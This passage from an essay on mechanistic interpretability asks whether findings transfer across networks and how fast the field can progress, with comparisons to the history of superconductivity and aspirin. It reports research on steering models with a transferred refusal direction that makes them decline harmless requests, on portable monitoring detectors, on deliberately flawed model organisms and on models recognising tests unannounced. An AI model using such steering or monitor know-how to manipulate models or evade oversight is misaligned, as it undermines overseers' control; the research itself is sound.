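|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 5 | 6 |

Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so a measure that compares neighbours gives a perfect score. But in A, cars are fairly close to cats and apples are far from them, while in B apples are fairly close to cats and cars are far away. Across all 15 pairs, the distances in A are almost uncorrelated with those in B (−0.08).

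Some similarity measures also give high scores to networks that have nothing in common. If a network describes each picture with thousands of random numbers, all the pictures end up about equally far apart. Two such networks have nearly identical tables of distances between pictures, so they score as similar although neither has learned anything. Another problem is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a lucky match.

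Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both problems by shuffling the captions among the pictures and measuring how high the best score could still be. They then measured how strongly language models' ability correlated with their similarity to image networks. The correction lowered this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for a popular measure of the overall arrangement, but left it near 0.85 for shared neighbours. Better language models do seem to match image networks more closely in which things they represent as alike, but there is little evidence that they match more closely in how alike those things are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise found that alignment weakened as the test required closer agreement on degrees of similarity.

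Even if two networks agreed perfectly on which inputs are neighbours, they might not have the same circuits, since they could group cats with dogs for different reasons. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that write computer code, points out that researchers mostly treat universality as a single yes-or-no question, although its parts have different answers. Anyone hoping to reuse a finding needs to know whether the next network comes from another training run, has a different size or design, or belongs to a new generation.

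### From one training run to another

Findings should carry over most easily between networks that share a design and training data and differ only in their initial random weights. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied attention heads that attend to the previous token in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models. These heads nearly always appeared after about 1,000 training steps, but their location varied. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. A researcher could expect to find such a head in a new run, but would have to locate it again.

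More complicated heads may match less well. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small model designs and paired each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another copy. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads matched less well in deeper models, and in later layers the poorly matched heads tended to be more important. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, made the copies much more alike.

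Some of the differences between runs may come from the instrument, the sparse autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same network from different random starts, and in one case only 30 per cent of the features matched. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that do recur carry most of the useful information. It makes sense to identify those features before looking for them in another network.

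### From one size or design to another

Until recently, attempts to move a direction from one language model to another had mixed results. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved steering vectors from a small Gemma model to a larger one to change the language of its answers. The vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) may have found out why. They studied 11 models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. For each of the 110 ordered pairs, they ran the same prompts through both models and fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's. They then used the map to carry over a refusal direction, which makes a model decline even harmless requests when researchers add it to the model's activations.

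With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the carried direction had 54 per cent of the effect of the target's own refusal direction. Adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised this to 102 per cent. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems gave 2 per cent, while random directions gave at most 1 per cent.

A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), but the prompts used to fit the map vary only in the first number. The fit then determines how to translate the 0.6 but not the 0.8. Adding a few prompts that vary in the second number fixes this. Armstrong and colleagues scored how much of a direction the prompts cover, and the score tracked success across more than 16,000 runs.

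The models' family and size hardly mattered once the map used the right prompts. A refusal direction from a Llama model with 1 billion weights worked on one with 70 billion at 101 per cent of full strength. This is the best evidence so far that language models share something researchers can use. It doesn't show that the models have the same circuits for refusal, because different circuits could respond to the direction in the same way.

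Detectors can move between models too. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each activation by its angles to the activations that a few hundred reference examples produce, as one can locate a town by its distances from several cities. Any model can process the same examples, so a detector trained on one model can work on another without retraining. On average, the detectors kept at least 85 per cent of their advantage over guessing. But in a test with misleading trivia questions, they kept only about 58 per cent, with the score falling from 89.1 to 72.5, where guessing scores 50.

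### From one generation to the next

Safety teams most need findings to hold when a new commercial model is released, but this is the case with the least evidence. Outsiders can't inspect the weights of most such models. The 11 models in the study by Armstrong and colleagues all came out before the end of 2024, and none was trained to reason at length.

The limited evidence is a reason for caution. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that a probe trained on one version of a model can lose accuracy when the model is trained further. Bakker and Louizos saw this too, although their detectors lost less accuracy than standard ones. A new generation of models can also change more than where a feature is located, as Nanda's team found when models began to reason at length.

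AI researchers have borrowed the term "model organism" for a model they deliberately train to have some flaw, so that they can practise finding it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the interpretability of such a model depends strongly on how its makers trained it. As with the ALS mice, success on one of these models may be weak evidence that a method will find flaws that arise in another way.

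### Common descent and common problems

Living things share a genetic code because they inherited it. There is no obvious reason why three uracils should stand for phenylalanine, but changing the code would alter thousands of proteins at once, so it has barely changed in billions of years. Squid and people, by contrast, evolved camera-like eyes separately because both needed to see. Both kinds of eye have what the problem requires, such as a lens, but differ in details that matter less, such as whether the nerve fibres run in front of the retina or behind it.

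Olah has compared the similarities between networks to those between animals' anatomies, which could be of either kind. Networks trained from scratch are more like the eyes, because each starts from its own random numbers and they share only their data, task and general design. This fits Trott's finding that previous-token heads appear reliably, since they help predict text, but not in the same place. Fine-tuned versions of one model do have a common ancestor.

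An odd effect called subliminal learning lets researchers compare ancestry with shared data. A "teacher" model that prefers, say, bears writes lists of numbers, and a "student" trained on those lists may come to prefer bears too. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tried this with two groups of small models. They counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference than every control student:

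| What teacher and student share | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data | 97% | 86% |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 37% |
| Data only | 16% | 48% |
| Neither | 19% | 37% |

The Pythia models were all trained on the same text and differed only in its order, while the OLMo models were trained on different collections. Ancestry mattered more in Pythia and data mattered more in OLMo, but the preference could also spread between models that shared neither. However, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found one model that didn't show the effect. These experiments tested preferences, not circuits, so they are only indirect evidence about what interpretability findings depend on.

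The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when developers change how they train models. If the explanation is ancestry, findings should often survive in a fine-tuned version of the same model, including arbitrary details such as which head does what, but be much less reliable in a model trained from scratch. If the explanation is shared data and training, findings should hold even in unrelated models, but only while developers keep training them in similar ways. Armstrong and colleagues' results favour the second explanation for refusal, because the directions carried between models worked equally well within and across families.

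That makes the finding about refusal less secure than the genetic code. A previous-token head should remain useful as long as models predict text one token at a time, but a refusal direction exists because developers train models to refuse. One of the 11 models, Mistral-7B, refused only 9 per cent of harmful requests before any intervention. Even its own refusal direction made it decline only 20 per cent of harmless ones, so Armstrong and colleagues left it out of their averages. Simon and colleagues want a theory of training to explain behaviour that many networks share, and such a theory might predict which findings would no longer hold under a new training method.

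## How long earlier sciences took and whether AI research can go faster

Interpretability researchers are in a hurry, because a finding can stop being true when developers change how they train models. Earlier sciences were mostly slow. This table gives the time between people first noticing or using something and someone explaining its internal mechanism.

| Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Hooke publishes drawings of cells, 1665 | Cell theory, 1839 | 174 |
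| Mendel's paper, 1866 | Double helix, 1953 | 87 |
| Mendel's paper, 1866 | Complete genetic code, 1966 | 100 |
| Boyle's law, 1662 | Maxwell's theory of gases, 1860 | 198 |
| Boyle's law, 1662 | Perrin's evidence for molecules, 1908 | 246 |
| Superconductivity, 1911 | Its explanation, 1957 | 46 |
| Aspirin goes on sale, 1899 | How it relieves pain, 1971 | 72 |
| High-temperature superconductivity, 1986 | Still no agreed explanation in 2025 | 39 or more |
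| Ether for surgery, 1846 | Still no full explanation of anaesthesia in 2025 | 179 or more |

### Where to start and stop the clock

These durations depend heavily on which dates we pick, as aspirin shows. In 1763 an English clergyman, Edward Stone, reported that willow bark, which contains a chemical related to aspirin, had relieved fevers in about 50 people. If we count from his report, it took 208 years to explain how aspirin works.

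John Vane found the explanation in London. He mixed ground-up guinea pig lung with a fatty acid, which the tissue turned into prostaglandins, substances that help cause pain, fever and inflammation. When he added aspirin, the tissue made less of them, and more aspirin reduced the amount further. Nobody could have planned this experiment before 1964, when two teams showed that the body makes prostaglandins from that fatty acid. Vane's result came only seven years later. One could apply a stricter standard and date the explanation to 1994, 231 years after Stone's letter, when researchers published the structure of the enzyme that aspirin disables.

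Seven years and 231 years are both fair answers, depending on the question. The 231-year figure includes generations of people who took the drug without trying to explain how it worked. Similarly, nobody in 1665 was looking for a cell theory, and most biologists ignored Mendel's paper until 1900. Counting from 1900 would cut the wait for the double helix from 87 years to 53.

### Puzzles that nobody has solved

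A list of solved puzzles also leaves out the ones that are taking longest. If every puzzle has the same small chance of being solved each year, the best estimate of the average wait is the total years people have waited on all puzzles, solved and unsolved, divided by the number solved.

Using the longest interval for each, the five solved cases in the table took a total of 638 years, or about 128 years per solution. The two open cases add at least 218 years and no solutions, which raises the estimate by a third, to 171 years. There are surely many more failures than these two, so estimating the speed of science from its textbook successes makes it look faster than it is. I wouldn't use 171 years as a forecast, because the cases are hand-picked and the chance of a solution is not the same every year.

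### Where the 46 years went

Asking what caused the delay in a particular case is more useful. Superconductivity is a good case because physicists left a long record of failed attempts to explain it. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury to about four degrees above absolute zero and found that its electrical resistance vanished. *Failed theories of superconductivity* (Schmalian, 2010) describes how Einstein, Bohr, Heisenberg, Feynman and others failed to explain this. The division into stages below is rough and isn't Schmalian's.

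| Period | Years | What physicists mainly lacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1911–1926 | 15 | A concept: quantum mechanics |
| 1926–1933 | 7 | An experiment on magnetic fields |
| 1933–1945 | 12 | People working on the problem |
| 1945–1950 | 5 | An experiment on heavier atoms |
| 1950–1957 | 7 | A concept: how attraction between electrons produces the superconducting state |

Einstein's 1922 attempt to explain superconductivity shows what the first stage was like. He suggested that the current ran along closed chains of molecules, which meant it should not be able to cross from one superconductor to another. Kamerlingh Onnes tested this with lead and tin, and the current crossed. Einstein reported the result in a postscript to his paper. The experiment was quick, but it didn't help anyone find the right theory. *Einstein and the Early Theory of Superconductivity, 1919-1922* points out that physicists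 did not yet have the idea of a quantum wave function, which they needed for a modern explanation.

Physicists developed quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926 and soon used it to explain magnets and ordinary metals, but not superconductors. Many theorists thought of a superconductor as a perfect conductor, a normal metal whose resistance had fallen to zero. Such a metal would trap any magnetic field inside it when it cooled. In 1933 Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld found that superconductors push the field out instead. Other laboratories could probably have done this experiment years earlier, but people thought they already knew the result.

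The Nazis took power in the same year, and many physicists left Germany or changed their priorities. The brothers Fritz and Heinz London, who both left, published an equation in 1935 that described the expulsion of the field very well but did not explain what the electrons were doing. Few people followed it up with a theory of the mechanism until after the war.

In 1950, two American teams found the next clue by comparing samples of mercury with atoms of different weights. As the average weight rose from 199.5 to 203.4 units, the temperature at which the mercury became superconducting fell from 4.185 to 4.146 kelvin, or about 1 per cent for a 2 per cent increase in weight. The same increase in weight slows the atoms' vibrations by about 1 per cent, so the vibrations had to be involved in superconductivity.

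Herbert Fröhlich had predicted this effect, and in the same year he and John Bardeen independently worked out that these vibrations make electrons attract each other slightly. Feynman agreed this was the right starting point, but tried to derive the superconducting state by adding small corrections to the behaviour of ordinary electrons, which can't be done. In 1957 Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer succeeded by starting with electrons bound in pairs.

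By this count, physicists spent 22 years without a concept they needed, 12 without an experiment and 12 with too few people. The categories overlap. For example, until 1923 only Kamerlingh Onnes's laboratory could make the liquid helium these experiments required, so instruments were also scarce in the first period.

### Which of these delays apply to networks

Interpretability researchers can record everything in a network, and many of their experiments take minutes, so their tools have held the field back less than a shortage of people has. In 2025, Amodei complained that interpretability got less attention than the constant stream of model releases, and he urged rival companies, academics and neuroscientists to work on it.

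A missing concept is the most worrying of the three causes of delay, partly because nobody can tell during such a delay how long it will last. Physicists in 1922 couldn't have known they were four years from quantum mechanics and 35 from an explanation of superconductivity. Interpretability researchers still lack an agreed definition of a feature, and they disagree about whether superposition, the idea behind several years of their work, describes neurons at all.

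The history of that idea is uncomfortably similar to that of the perfect conductor. Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit behind *Zoom In*'s car example in 2019, and Cammarata knows of no second published circuit like it. If Cammarata is right that they misread it, the mistake went undiscovered for about seven years, even though researchers had all the weights and could have found it at any time by checking whether any later neuron used that combination of dog neurons.

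How patient we should be with mechanistic interpretability depends on when the field began. It is 12 years old if we follow Amodei, who dates its early era from 2014, when researchers were starting to find meaningful neurons in image networks. But it is 40 if we count from 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, and found that some of its neurons stood for nationality or generation. Superconductivity was discovered in 1911. Twelve years later, quantum mechanics did not yet exist, and a lack of progress was little evidence about the methods. By 1951, forty years after the discovery, physicists had the main clues, and they explained superconductivity six years later.

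The later date seems fairer to me, because few people looked inside networks between 1986 and 2014. But people have known for four decades how to find an occasional meaningful neuron.

### What AI agents can do

AI could end the shortage of researchers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026) describes human expertise as a bottleneck, since someone has to form a hypothesis, design an experiment and then revise the hypothesis. Agents, which are AI models that use tools and work through many steps by themselves, can now do all of this.

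*Mechanist* (2026) describes a system that needs only a topic from a person. One agent proposes hypotheses, and the system designs and runs experiments to test them, using a library of 32 interpretability methods. Another agent checks that the data are reliable and that every reported result came from an experiment that was actually run. If the results don't hold up, the system revises the hypothesis or the experiment and tries again. Four case studies show that the process runs from start to finish, but they are not enough to show how often its conclusions are right.

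Other tests had less encouraging results. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could use sparse autoencoders to make discoveries. The agents could design comparisons that ruled out false candidates, but often misinterpreted the measurements. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports a similar gap in existing methods, which increasingly automate the search for a circuit but leave most of the explaining to people.

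Agents don't always benefit from looking inside a model, either. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, cites a finding that current mechanistic tools gave them no clear advantage. One of these tools was the activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. By contrast, agents with the text descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed could succeed in an audit even without seeing the model's training data. Agents can also question the model without using any internal tools.

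Checking the agents' work may become the new bottleneck. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) notes that their findings can vary a lot from run to run, and that there is often no known answer to compare them with. If many agents produce different explanations, checking them could take up the time the agents saved.

Automation has gone further in AI research as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how much of this research AI performs, and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives the results. In August 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, led about 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude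 collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how the company did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Claude is not an ideal judge of its own importance. The figures also cover AI research in general, so Claude's share of interpretability work could be much higher or lower.

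### Whether faster experiments help people find concepts

If experiments become much faster but concepts take as long as ever, the total time falls less than one might hope. In the case of superconductivity, suppose that everything except the missing concepts had gone $s$ times faster. The wait would have been

$$22 + \frac{24}{s}$$

years. If $s$ is 2, this comes to 34 years. If $s$ is 100, it is still a little over 22.

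This is too pessimistic in one way, because experiments also rule out bad concepts. Kamerlingh Onnes very quickly ruled out Einstein's chains, and Meissner and Ochsenfeld made the perfect-conductor model hard to defend. But people have to accept the result. Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, was still building a theory around perfect conductivity 14 years after Meissner and Ochsenfeld's experiment, and repeating the experiment more times would not have helped.

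AI might also supply the concepts. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Choosing good next steps is part of research, but researchers can do it while holding a wrong concept, as those who mistook superconductors for perfect conductors did.

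The best evidence on the overall effect comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance may account for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence.

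Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. An agent trying to make a program run faster can measure whether it has succeeded, but interpretability researchers have no such measure of whether "feature" is the right concept. AI may therefore speed up work on building models more than work on understanding them.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that without AI speeding up research, dangerous models would be four years away and a reliable method for inspecting them would be six. If AI doubles the speed of work on both, the method arrives one year after the models instead of two. If AI doubles the speed of building models but makes interpretability research only 1.2 times as fast, the method takes five years and arrives three years after the models.

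### The goal for 2027

In April 2025, Amodei gave dates for the race between interpretability and AI capabilities. Anthropic's goal was that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei separately bet on a reliable brain scan for AI models within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the scan could come three to nine years after the models that most need it.

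As of December 2026, Anthropic has not reached the 2027 goal. It has about one month left if "by 2027" means the start of the year, and about thirteen if it means the end. Interpretability tools find real problems, such as models that recognise a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic uses some of these tools to monitor models in production. But Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's interpretability team now favours work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months, which could be as late as mid-2028.

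Developers could partly test whether the tools meet the goal by having one team plant flaws in models and another look for them. If the tools find only half of all flaws, they will find five out of five by luck about 3 per cent of the time, so five successes in a row would be decent evidence that they find most. Showing that they find more than 90 per cent would take 29 successes in a row. The test would measure only how well the tools find the kinds of flaw that people think to plant.

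The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks there is less time than that. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. An extrapolation from such an uncertain estimate is weak evidence about a date, but it does suggest that nobody should count on having until 2035.

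### A subject that won't keep still

Physicists also had the advantage that their subject stayed the same. Mercury was the same metal when Bardeen explained its superconductivity in 1957 as when Kamerlingh Onnes cooled it in 1911, so findings about it did not go out of date. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, have moved from image classifiers to language models to models that reason at length, and the newest can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

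If researchers make $r$ useful findings during each generation of models, and a share $s$ of everything they know still holds for the next generation, their stock of valid findings levels off at

$$\frac{r}{1-s}$$

If each generation of models yields 10 findings and half of all findings carry over to the next, the stock never exceeds 20. Doubling the pace of research raises that limit to 40, while raising the share that carries over from half to nine tenths raises it to 100. If companies release new generations twice as often and research goes no faster, the limit falls to 10. Real findings are not interchangeable, but by this arithmetic agents would probably do more good by finding out which results carry over than by producing more results about one model.

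The other option is to slow down the development of models. Amodei argued in 2025 that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of a year or two over China, and that democracies could use some of that time to work on interpretability. A year or two is very little compared with the intervals in the table, though it is a lot for a field that is 12 years old by one count.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a newer proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who has suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on a model's loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, is eager to work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss. Loss measures a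 model after the first stage of training, so it does not account for the later stage, in which the model learns to solve scientific problems and write code.

Choosing the milestone would be at least as hard as choosing the limit. If physicists had made such a promise about superconductors, the Londons would have met a milestone in 1935 that required accurate predictions about magnetic fields, but one that required explaining the mechanism would have taken until 1957.
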